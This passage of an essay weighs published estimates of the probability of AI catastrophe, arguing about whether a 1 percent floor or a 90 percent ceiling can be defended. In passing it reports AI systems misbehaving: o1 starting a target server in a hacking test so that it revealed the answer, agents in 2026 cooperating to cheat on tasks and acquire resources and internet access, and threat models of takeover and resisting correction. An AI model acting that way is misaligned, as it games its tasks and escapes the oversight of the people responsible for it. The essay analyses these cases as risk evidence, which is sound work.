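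The sceptics' figures are more than three years old, and nobody seems to have asked the same 22 people again. The sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so its faster arrival contradicts only part of their case. But it gives a dangerous system more time to act before 2100, and the shortage of time was one of their main reasons for a low figure.

### Thorstad's one in five million

The philosopher David Thorstad, in his review of Carlsmith's report, gave a far lower estimate of 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, for existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a 75 percent chance that advanced planning systems would be possible and affordable by then, so doubts about progress hardly lower his total. It is low mostly because he gave a 0.1 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 0.5 percent chance that AI failures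 would grow until humanity lost power.

Those answers and the 75 percent multiply to about 0.0004 percent, so his other three answers must multiply to about 5 percent. Replacing both very low answers with Carlsmith's 40 percent would raise his total by a factor of 32,000, but only to 0.64 percent.

Thorstad has two main objections to the usual case for catastrophe. One concerns rapid self-improvement, the idea that AI which improves AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that this needs implausibly fast growth, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth can also stall when a single input, such as energy or the speed of experiments, fails to keep up.

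Thorstad's other objection concerns power-seeking. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, state the standard view that almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so it will seek power. Thorstad replies that even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. Few people would kill for money, although it is useful for nearly every human goal.

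Both objections are serious, but neither justifies a probability as low as 0.1 percent. Refuting an argument for a claim only returns a person to the probability they gave the claim before hearing the argument. To go lower, Thorstad relies on a principle he openly defends, that very large claims need strong support before they deserve even a small probability. But the claim given 0.1 percent is fairly modest, since it is only that one kind of system is much harder to build than another. To be 99.9 percent sure that this is false, a person needs positive evidence that safe systems are about as easy to build.

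Thorstad gave his answers by 2023 and does not seem to have replaced them. METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which somewhat weakens his case on self-improvement, but a pace 1.9 times the old one is still far from the explosive growth he argues against. Recent evidence that models misbehave in tests bears more directly on the 0.1 percent he gave the harder-to-build claim. Even if that evidence favoured the claim by a factor of 10, it would raise his answer only to 1 percent and his total to one in 500,000.

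### LeCun and the asteroid

Yann LeCun's position is harder to quantify. Growiec and Prettner give his estimate as "a confident 0%" in their text and as below 0.01 percent in a table, citing a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI for both. LeCun is also widely reported to have said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. If LeCun meant the comparison literally, his probability for AI is below 0.0001 percent, less than a hundredth of the 0.01 percent in the table. He may have meant only that the risk is negligible.

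A rough model shows how much confidence the literal version needs. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), the chance that it takes over decision-making (*p*₂), the chance that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃), and the chance that an aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction (*p*₄):

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

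They suggest that someone could reach 0.01 percent with a 50 percent chance of arrival and 1 percent for each of the other three probabilities. These inputs are their illustration, not LeCun's. Reaching one in a million with the same chance of arrival requires about 0.1 percent for each of the other three. A takeover in this model includes people handing decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, so 0.1 percent for *p*₂ looks hard to defend.

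LeCun argues that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, that engineers will build later systems to pursue set objectives within fixed limits, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. These are reasons to consider catastrophe unlikely, but he has not explained why they justify odds of a million to one. If there is a 1 percent chance that he is wrong about how such systems will behave, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if he is, that alone adds 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, to the total probability.

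He held this view before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about extinction.

### Garfinkel's 0.4 percent

Ben Garfinkel is perhaps the most difficult case for a defender of the floor, because he takes the danger seriously and has worked on AI governance for years. In 2020 he put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 percent. He had once been about ten times as worried, but lowered his estimate after examining the classic arguments closely. He thought even this lower estimate was "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

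His later review of Carlsmith's report gave 0.4 percent by 2070. He gave 30 percent to advanced systems being possible, 15 percent to safe ones being much harder to build, and 30 percent to failures growing into disempowerment. Those three multiply to 1.35 percent. To reach 0.4 percent, his other three answers must multiply to about 30 percent, so none of them can be much lower than that. His lowest answer was therefore 15 percent, which does not require great confidence.

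Recent progress suggests raising Garfinkel's first answer to 95 percent, which brings his total to 1.3 percent. But someone who also thinks recent work on alignment justifies lowering the second answer from 15 percent to 11 would bring the total back to 0.9 percent. Garfinkel does not appear to have published revised answers, so it is unclear whether his total would now be above or below one percent.

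### Why one percent?

People who put the probability below one percent can fairly reject the charge that they are unreasonable, because the proposed floor is a round number and nobody has shown that 0.3 percent is irrational. If people usually stated risks in parts per thousand, the floor might well have been one in a thousand.

Assigning a probability of 46.4 percent to each of Carlsmith's six premises gives a product of 1 percent, and assigning 38 percent to each gives 0.3 percent. No evidence about AI is precise enough to show that 46 percent is reasonable for such a premise and 38 percent is not. The odds for the two products differ by a factor of 3.4, which is about the strength of the evidence from a medical trial with a barely significant result. A defender of a strict 1 percent floor has to claim that informal arguments about future technology can be weighed more finely than that.

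The defender can answer that a boundary can be real even if it is blurred, just as some men are clearly bald although nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man bald. If the difference between 1 and 0.3 percent is too small to matter, the same can be said of the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 percent, and enough of these steps lead to one in a billion, which is hard to defend. The argument that the difference is too small to matter is therefore a good defence of Garfinkel's 0.4 percent and, to some extent, of the median sceptic's 0.12 percent, but it does little to support one in five million.

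Even so, a tiny total can come from answers that each look ordinary. Six answers of 10 percent multiply to one in a million. But recent progress makes it hard to give only 10 percent to the first two, that advanced systems will become possible and that people will have strong reasons to build them. If both are close to certain, the remaining four must average about 3 percent to keep the total at one in a million. Carlsmith gave 95 percent to the last of them, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who agrees with him must average about 1 percent on the other three, even though each large failure makes the next one easier to believe.

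## The case against near-certainty of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky told a journalist who later profiled him that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing the journalist, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, said the chance of human extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Anyone who proposes a ceiling of 90 or 95 percent has to answer the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

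### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying that engineers grow AI instead of crafting it. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, each by a tiny amount in whatever direction makes the correct output more probable, until the system performs well. Nobody designs or can fully read the thinking that results.

They also think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it something like wants. Gowers argued the opposite in a conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, saying that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants in the first place. The book's answer is that a chess program "wants" to win in the only sense that matters, because it keeps finding moves that lead to a win. During one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the server it was supposed to attack wasn't running, and worked out how to start it in a way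 that revealed the answer.

An AI's wants need not be the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to love ice cream and invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences, and almost any such preferences would be easier to satisfy with the matter and energy that people depend on. They also argue that humans would be a nuisance to it, since humans could start a nuclear war or build a rival system. And people would have only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill them.

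Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, singles out the distinction between hard calls and easy calls in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is easy to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, though nobody can say which numbers will win, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace each molecule. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they explain that their story of an AI takeover isn't a prediction, because any detailed story is improbable, but they think nearly all such stories end the same way.

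This is a good answer to people who reject the whole argument because one scenario sounds far-fetched. It also explains how two people who stress their ignorance of the future can be so confident about one part of it.

### A conditional claim

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers superintelligence built with anything like present techniques. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say they don't mean the title as complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises the argument in *Book Review*, agrees with it but would put "probably" before "dies".

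Someone can accept the book's claim and still have a much lower overall probability of catastrophe, because humanity might not build the kind of system it describes. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI puts the probability of doom at 40 percent and says the other 60 percent is largely "we can pause". Yudkowsky dislikes single figures. In a thread quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asks for probabilities conditional on what people do, and complains that people with the same number may have very different models.

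Soares's overall estimate of the risk is also high. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he thinks a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If 90 percent of the children whom AI doesn't kill finish school, his view implies a risk above 47 percent within about 18 years. That figure is well below either ceiling.

### Yampolskiy's nines

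Roman Yampolskiy gives the most extreme of the well-known estimates, 99.99 percent, for a different main reason. He told Info-Tech Research Group that superintelligence appears to be only a few years away and that nobody has any idea how to control it. In an earlier paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he made the stronger claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI. According to Business Insider, he thinks control would require a "perpetual safety machine" that would have to work for every later system as well as the next few.

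Even if he is right that no safeguard lasts forever, the chance of disaster by 2100 depends on how often safeguards fail. If superhuman AI existed from now on and had a 1 percent chance each year of escaping control and causing disaster, the chance of disaster would be 52 percent by 2100 and over 99.99 percent within a thousand years. To reach 99.99 percent by 2100, the yearly chance would have to be nearly 12 percent. A proof that perfect control is impossible can therefore show that disaster is close to certain in the long run without showing that it is close to certain this century.

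Yampolskiy could reply that the danger isn't spread out, because the first superintelligence would escape at once. But that is the kind of argument Yudkowsky and Soares make, and the impossibility of perpetual control adds little to it. Losing control is also a broader outcome than extinction. The definition of "uncontrollable" he gave Newsweek covers systems that act against human intentions, resist shutdown and *potentially* cause harm, so a system could meet it without killing anyone.

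When the interviewer at Info-Tech asked whether his figure needed more nines, Yampolskiy said, "Keep adding nines," explaining that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. But to raise the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, a new reason must have a 90 percent chance of being right if all the earlier ones are wrong. If it has only a 20 percent chance, the probability rises to 99.92 percent.

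### Could politics stop it?

The most direct argument for a ceiling is that humanity could survive in several ways, and anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 95 percent must think all of them will almost certainly fail. One of these ways is a political halt, whose prospects have changed the most in the past year. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that they wanted to pace the development of AI. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by December Amodei had published a second essay, setting out five things that AI legislation needs. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

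Someone who fully accepts the book's argument might put the risk at 99.5 percent if anyone builds superintelligence. To stay above 90 percent overall, they must think the chance that nobody builds it by 2100 is below 9.5 percent; to stay above 95 percent, they must think it is below 4.5 percent. Each limit has to cover the combined chance of a technical dead end, a treaty that holds, and a disaster that sets the industry back by decades.

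Pessimists answer that a company that slows down for a year will still reach dangerous AI, and that a ban would have to hold in every country until someone found a reliable method of alignment. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, doesn't expect any meaningful pause. Yudkowsky has called for a treaty that shuts AI development down, and told the New York Times that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (reported in The Decoder's *“If anyone builds it, everyone dies” researchers warn*). But he doubted in an older interview, Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that any reasonable law could delay AI for long in a world full of computers.

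The events of 2026 can support either side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a summer in which groups of AI agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, while OpenAI was slow to disclose what had happened. Others find it encouraging that the incidents came early, did limited damage and frightened politicians. Quirk points out that the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the weapons but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". Putting the chance of a lasting halt at only one or two percent would require a lot of confidence about international politics over 74 years.

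*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes Yudkowsky's more general reply as a logistic success curve. He thinks humanity is doing so badly in so many ways that any single improvement hardly helps. If the odds of survival are 1 to 999, an improvement that doubles them raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Reaching about 50 percent would take ten such improvements.

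The mathematics is right, but it applies only if humanity is at the bottom of the curve. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance that humanity is in the middle, where survival is about as likely as not. That possibility alone gives humanity about a 10 percent chance of survival. To put the chance of catastrophe above 95 percent, they would have to be at least 90 percent sure that humanity is below the middle.

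Seru suggests that catastrophe could also be avoided if AI coexists with people despite not being "aligned" in the way its developers wanted. Readers of *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* objected that a similar list of hopeful possibilities was more speculative than the dangers. The objection is fair for some of these possibilities. Relying on a machine's kindness is a poor plan, but even a low chance of kindness counts against a claim that catastrophe is 99 percent likely.

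### How often people who are 99 percent sure are right

Extreme confidence is often misplaced, even on trivia questions. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that people who are 99 percent sure of their answers are right only about 80 percent of the time. They may know even less than the 80 percent score implies, because guessing gives the right answer half the time, so someone who knew 60 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 80 percent.

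Nobody has comparable data for arguments about new technology, and justifying such numbers would take a very long record. To be reasonably sure that a person's 99.5 percent predictions are wrong no more than once in 200, one would want to see about 600 of them come true without a failure. The same standard would require about 30,000 predictions at 99.99 percent, but only 29 at 90 percent.

The book doesn't supply a record like that. Quirk searched it for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen examples. Most concern superintelligence itself, so nobody can check them yet. A few come from the past, such as the prediction that chess programs would stop throwing away their queens. One of these failed. When an airliner broke apart in the air in 1972, it would have been an easy call that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant on board, would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares chose that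 example to show that there is hope, so it doesn't show how often easy calls fail.

Pessimists can fairly reply that extreme confidence isn't a mistake in itself, since people are rightly much more than 99 percent sure that their lottery ticket will lose. They can also reply that sceptics are overconfident too. AI reached Olympiad gold by July 2025, although the median superforecaster in 2022 was almost 98 percent sure that it would not.

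But we know how a lottery works. Each number is equally likely to be drawn, and anyone can count the tickets. Physicists can make a similar calculation for the ice cube. Quirk objects that such comparisons imply the kind of confidence we have in natural laws. A similar prediction about AI would require knowing how training selects among the goals a system could end up with.

### Disputes over particular steps

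Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, object to the pessimists' argument that AI will probably have bad goals because there are many more bad goals than good ones. The same reasoning would also suggest that neural networks can't learn anything useful, since far more ways of fitting the training data fail on new examples than succeed. Networks usually do well on new examples, so training must strongly favour some solutions over others.

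Pessimists can reply that success on new examples shows that a system has learned the task, but not why it performs it. Good behaviour in safety tests doesn't show why the system behaves well either. So Belrose and Pope have shown that the counting argument doesn't establish that bad goals are nearly certain, but they haven't shown that training produces good ones.

The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. One reader of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* thought the comparison helped intuition but wasn't decisive, because Yudkowsky and Soares's book mostly doesn't address how evolution differs from reinforcement learning. Another reader thought the missing arguments might be in the book's online appendices. One difference is that developers can examine a system during training and change how they train it, which evolution can't do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that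 developers see only behaviour, and that small errors matter more as a system becomes more powerful.

Paul Christiano disputes the speed of the process and the difficulty of the problem. In the exchanges that Longterm Wiki collects, he expects AI that improves AI to work much as human researchers do, while Yudkowsky expects extremely fast self-improvement to come before superhuman contributions in other fields. Events so far fit Christiano's view better, since AI settled famous problems in mathematics when METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was still below a factor of two. A sudden acceleration could still come later, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano himself went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how quickly AI might now advance.

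Christiano thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on his own failure to solve alignment when judging how hard it is. Society has made very little effort to solve it, and Christiano doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. If a small group would fail 80 percent of the time at a problem that a large field could solve, and always at one that nobody could, then its failure is only weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The main weakness of this reply is that a large field needs years to do its work and may not have them.

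Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' survey of researchers, has argued that an AI's values could differ from people's without causing disaster, just as people's values differ from each other's. She also suspects that people worried about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited.

Grace and Christiano both think the risk is substantial. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives Grace's overall probability of doom as 19 percent, including some outcomes short of extinction. Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent. In September 2026, according to Axios, he wrote that unless alignment methods improve, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence, and that most people could then die. That is close to the book's view, but he disagrees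 with it more about whether those methods will improve.

Someone can accept most of the argument for catastrophe and still put its probability below a ceiling such as 95 percent. Quirk agrees that AI will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would refuse to serve its makers or would choose to use its power against people. Someone who gives the first of these two steps 80 percent, and the second 80 percent if the first is true, gets 64 percent for both. To stay above 95 percent, they would have to average about 97.5 percent per step. Quirk thinks the exact figure hardly matters, since even 10 percent would be a reason not to build such a system.

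### What bond markets expect

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked for evidence in financial markets. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.) People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have less reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the standard model the relationship is roughly:

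real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (dislike of uneven spending × growth)

If the chance of extinction were the same every year, different beliefs would add these amounts to the rate:

| Belief about extinction | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% within 20 years | 26 percentage points |
| 95% by 2100 | 4.0 |
| 10% within 10 years | 1.1 |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14 |
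| 1% by 2100 | 0.01 |

Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. As the table shows, interest rates could be used to detect a widespread belief that doom is nearly certain and soon. They can't be used to distinguish a 1 percent risk from none, so they provide no evidence against a floor on the risk.

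The argument from low interest rates also has limits as an argument for a ceiling. Safe and unsafe AI would both raise rates, so low rates are evidence that investors don't expect the technology soon, not that they expect it to be safe. An investor who correctly foresees extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree before it happens. One critic added that people facing likely disaster might keep saving for the cases in which they survive.

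Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth can affect rates differently. Someone who expects AI to invent a treatment for ageing, for example, might save more to afford it, which would lower rates. This weakens low rates as evidence that investors don't expect prosperity from AI, but not as evidence that they don't expect extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a reason for rates to rise. If a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households will compete for wealth beforehand. In his model, this competition raises one-year rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. On that view, low rates are stronger evidence that investors expect nothing dramatic, but high rates would not show that they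 fear extinction.

The original rates predate nearly all of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. Investors have changed their minds about how much AI matters, since Axios reported that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. But investors killed in a catastrophe couldn't benefit from their shares, so share prices mainly reflect what investors expect if people survive.

How much low interest rates should reassure a pessimist depends on how well investors can foresee such a danger. Suppose there were a 20 percent chance that rates would have risen by now if doom were near, and no chance otherwise. Low rates would then lower a 99 percent credence in doom only to 98.8 percent. If the chance were 90 percent, they would lower it to about 91 percent. Markets were slow to react to COVID-19 in early 2020, even though a pandemic is a more familiar danger, so the 20 percent figure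 seems closer to the truth.

### Ranges that leave out both ends

Some well-informed people give ranges that exclude both tiny probabilities and near-certainty. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has given 10 to 90 percent. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, have each given about 5 to 50 percent.

Leike's range is so wide that moving from one end to the other takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. It still excludes many people, including the typical AI researcher, at about 5 percent, and Yudkowsky, at 99.5 percent. Legg's and Shear's ranges exclude fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith an estimate of 65 percent. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing such figures directly,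 because people define doom differently and assume different periods and conditions.

The published figures appear to be statements of personal uncertainty. Someone who says "10 to 90 percent" may mean that they can't narrow it down, and may not think a colleague at 3 percent is unreasonable. None of the three has published a derivation of the endpoints.

### Is the ceiling as well supported as the floor?

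The usual ceiling of 90 percent on the probability of catastrophe is a stronger claim than the usual floor of 1 percent. A 1 percent floor corresponds to a 99 percent ceiling, which leaves at least a 1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. A 90 percent ceiling corresponds to a 10 percent floor, which few defenders of a floor would accept. It is therefore much easier to argue that Yampolskiy should come down to 99 percent than that Soares should come down to 90.

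In another respect, a ceiling is easier to support than a floor, because it needs only reasonable doubt about one step towards catastrophe, while a floor needs a minimum probability for every step.

Survival is also the status quo, and forecasters usually do well to assume that things will go on much as before. People have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong each time. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this argument and calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. The status quo is a sensible starting point for estimating whether everyone will be dead in 2100.

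Humanity's long survival is a much worse starting point for estimating what happens once AI far beyond human ability exists, because humanity has never lived alongside such AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reply, as the concerned forecasters did to the sceptics, that survival is the extraordinary claim. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who finds their book overconfident, recommends reading it in light of Arthur C. Clarke's first law, which says that distinguished elderly scientists are usually right when they call something possible and usually wrong when they call something impossible. By that rule, a reader should take seriously the warning that AI could kill everyone, but doubt the claim that no safety strategy could work. Both halves of this advice support an estimate in the middle of the range, but they don't show how far below certainty it should be.

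Much of the support for a 90 percent ceiling comes from the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be 99 percent likely to cause a catastrophe would put the overall risk at 79 percent if they gave it an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and at 98 percent if they gave it a 99 percent chance. As AI advances, the chance that nobody builds it shrinks unless governments intervene, and defenders of the ceiling have to rely more on showing that people could survive its arrival.

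## The objection that no bound can be defended

Defenders of floors and defenders of ceilings both think the evidence can show some probabilities of AI catastrophe to be unreasonable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the evidence is too poor to support any figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing past frequencies, a trusted theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that none of these works for extinction by AI. The argument applies to bounds as well as estimates, because a floor of 1 percent also needs justification.

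An insurer using past frequencies to estimate a driver's accident risk might get answers that vary by 20 percent depending on which other drivers it compares the driver with, which is good enough for setting premiums. For extinction by AI, however, Freitas-Groff's different ways of combining reference classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

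A good theory can make up for a lack of frequency data. Nobody has seen an asteroid threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to a loss of control.

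Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting records applies directly to a 1 percent floor. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better. Few events fall below 1 percent, and the Brier penalty for reporting 1 percent instead of one in a million is only about 0.0001. So a person could overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000 without anyone being able to tell from their record.

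Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are pushed up by scoring rules, which reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the mean of a range instead of the median. Someone who thinks 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally plausible would report about 3.4 percent, although the median is 0.1 percent. But the mean is the right number for that person to act on, as critics of Bates's simulated worlds pointed out. The estimate is hard to defend because nobody can check whether 10 percent deserved a third of the weight.

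They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they are happy for private decision-makers to use such forecasts, but they are concerned about governments using them. In their view, a government that restricts AI needs a justification the public can examine, and a disputed belief that sensible citizens may not share isn't enough. This is a good reason to demand more than a survey median before passing a costly law. But the belief that the risk is negligible is also controversial, and a government that acts on it exposes people to a danger they may not accept.

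### What the numbers are for

Two journalists made similar complaints after Hubinger's post. One was Shendruk (2026), whose *Stop trusting the extinction math* called a probability of this kind "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining many hunches only produces another. She is right that averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. It can remove errors in different directions, but nobody knows how much of the error in these estimates is of that kind. Her claim that the numbers have no data behind them goes too far, since test results and the extinctions of other species are data, though weak. She also reported Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes his claim considerably more alarming.

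Shendruk worries that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening, such as fraud using faked videos. That may be true, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what forecasts of AI catastrophe are meant to achieve. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make decisions, and even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He described planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a probability of AI catastrophe whether to prepare for a sudden takeover or a gradual collapse.

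Harford was more interested in a project involving Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters predict losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance that AI causes a loss of life on the largest scale below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which might reveal something about the larger ones, but little about an AI that causes no visible harm until it is able to take over.

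### What a refusal to estimate implies

The usual reply to these critics is that governments have to decide anyway, and any decision implies a rough probability. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a mass-death catastrophe by a tenth. If a government values each of 800 million lives at $1 million, the catastrophe would cost $800 trillion, and the programme pays for itself if the chance is above 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

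This reply shows less than people sometimes think. If a government refuses to pay for a programme, we can infer only that it puts the probability on one side of a threshold, not what figure it would give. It may also have refused because it doubted that the programme would work. And even if every choice implies a probability, that probability may not be justified.

Still, the critics make such judgements themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist with an estimate of 15 percent. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own cut-off near 0.015 percent. They also wrote that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They had promised to defend the claim in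 a later essay, but that defence would need the kind of evidence they find missing from their opponents' case.

Another reply is that evidence too weak to support a single number may support an imprecise credence, which is a range such as 5 to 20 percent. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) cites the philosopher James Joyce's view that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. Models of imprecise credence have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

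A critic can ask where the ends of the range come from. Someone whose range is 1 to 90 percent has ruled out 0.5 and 95 percent, and must defend that choice. But someone who rules out nothing can't learn from evidence. If their range contains every probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves each number in it but leaves the range unchanged. The same evidence would turn a range of 1 to 90 percent into one of 9 to 99 percent. Anyone who hopes to learn from evidence has to exclude some probabilities at the start, though this argument doesn't show which ones.

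### Two policies and one range

Suppose a government's credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100, if it does nothing, is the range from 1 to 90 percent. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of value. The government can do nothing or adopt one of two policies. Inspections of AI companies cost 1 unit and cut the risk by a fifth. A long moratorium costs 100 units, mostly in delayed medicines and lost growth, and cuts the risk by half. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without either policy, their expected gains over doing nothing are:

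inspections: 0.2 × 1,000*p* − 1 = 200*p* − 1

moratorium: 0.5 × 1,000*p* − 100 = 500*p* − 100

| Probability of catastrophe | Gain from inspections | Gain from moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −95 |
| 10% | 19 | −50 |
| 33% | 65 | 65 |
| 90% | 179 | 350 |

Inspections are better than doing nothing at every value in the range. The moratorium is worse than doing nothing below 20 percent and better above it. The two policies are equally good at 33 percent.

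To choose between them, the government needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several. One rule, maximality, allows any option that no rival beats across the whole range. It rules out doing nothing, because inspections are better across the whole range, but allows both policies, because each is better than the other in part of the range.

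Another rule, which decision theorists call gamma-maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. All three options are worst when *p* is 90 percent, where the expected loss is 900 units with no policy, 721 with inspections and 550 with the moratorium, so a government following this rule would choose the moratorium. If it instead compared gains over doing nothing, it would choose inspections, because their worst gain is 1 unit and the moratorium's is −95. A cautious person therefore has to decide whether to guard against the catastrophe or the wasted cost.

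The two rules also respond differently to changes in the floor and the ceiling:

| Range | Allowed by maximality | Chosen by worst case (total loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90% | inspections, moratorium | moratorium |
| 0.1–90% | nothing, inspections, moratorium | moratorium |
| 1–30% | inspections | inspections |
| 40–90% | moratorium | moratorium |

Lowering the floor to 0.1 percent makes doing nothing permissible under maximality, because inspections cost more than they are worth at that probability. The lower floor doesn't affect the worst-case rule, which in this example depends only on the ceiling. A ceiling of 30 percent would settle the matter under both rules. For these policies, it matters much more whether anyone can justify a ceiling below 33 percent than whether they can justify a floor of 1 percent.

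Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules reject an option if a single rival is better at every probability in the range. If the range shrinks to one number, both rules select the option with the highest expected value.

The worst-case rule can lead to odd choices. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies it to simple bets, valuing each at the least favourable probability. If the probability of a mass-death catastrophe is put at 1 to 90 percent, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $1, and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't is worth $10. Someone offered each ticket separately for $15 would refuse both, even though the pair costs $30 and is certain to pay $100. A government that judges its policies one at a time could make the same mistake.

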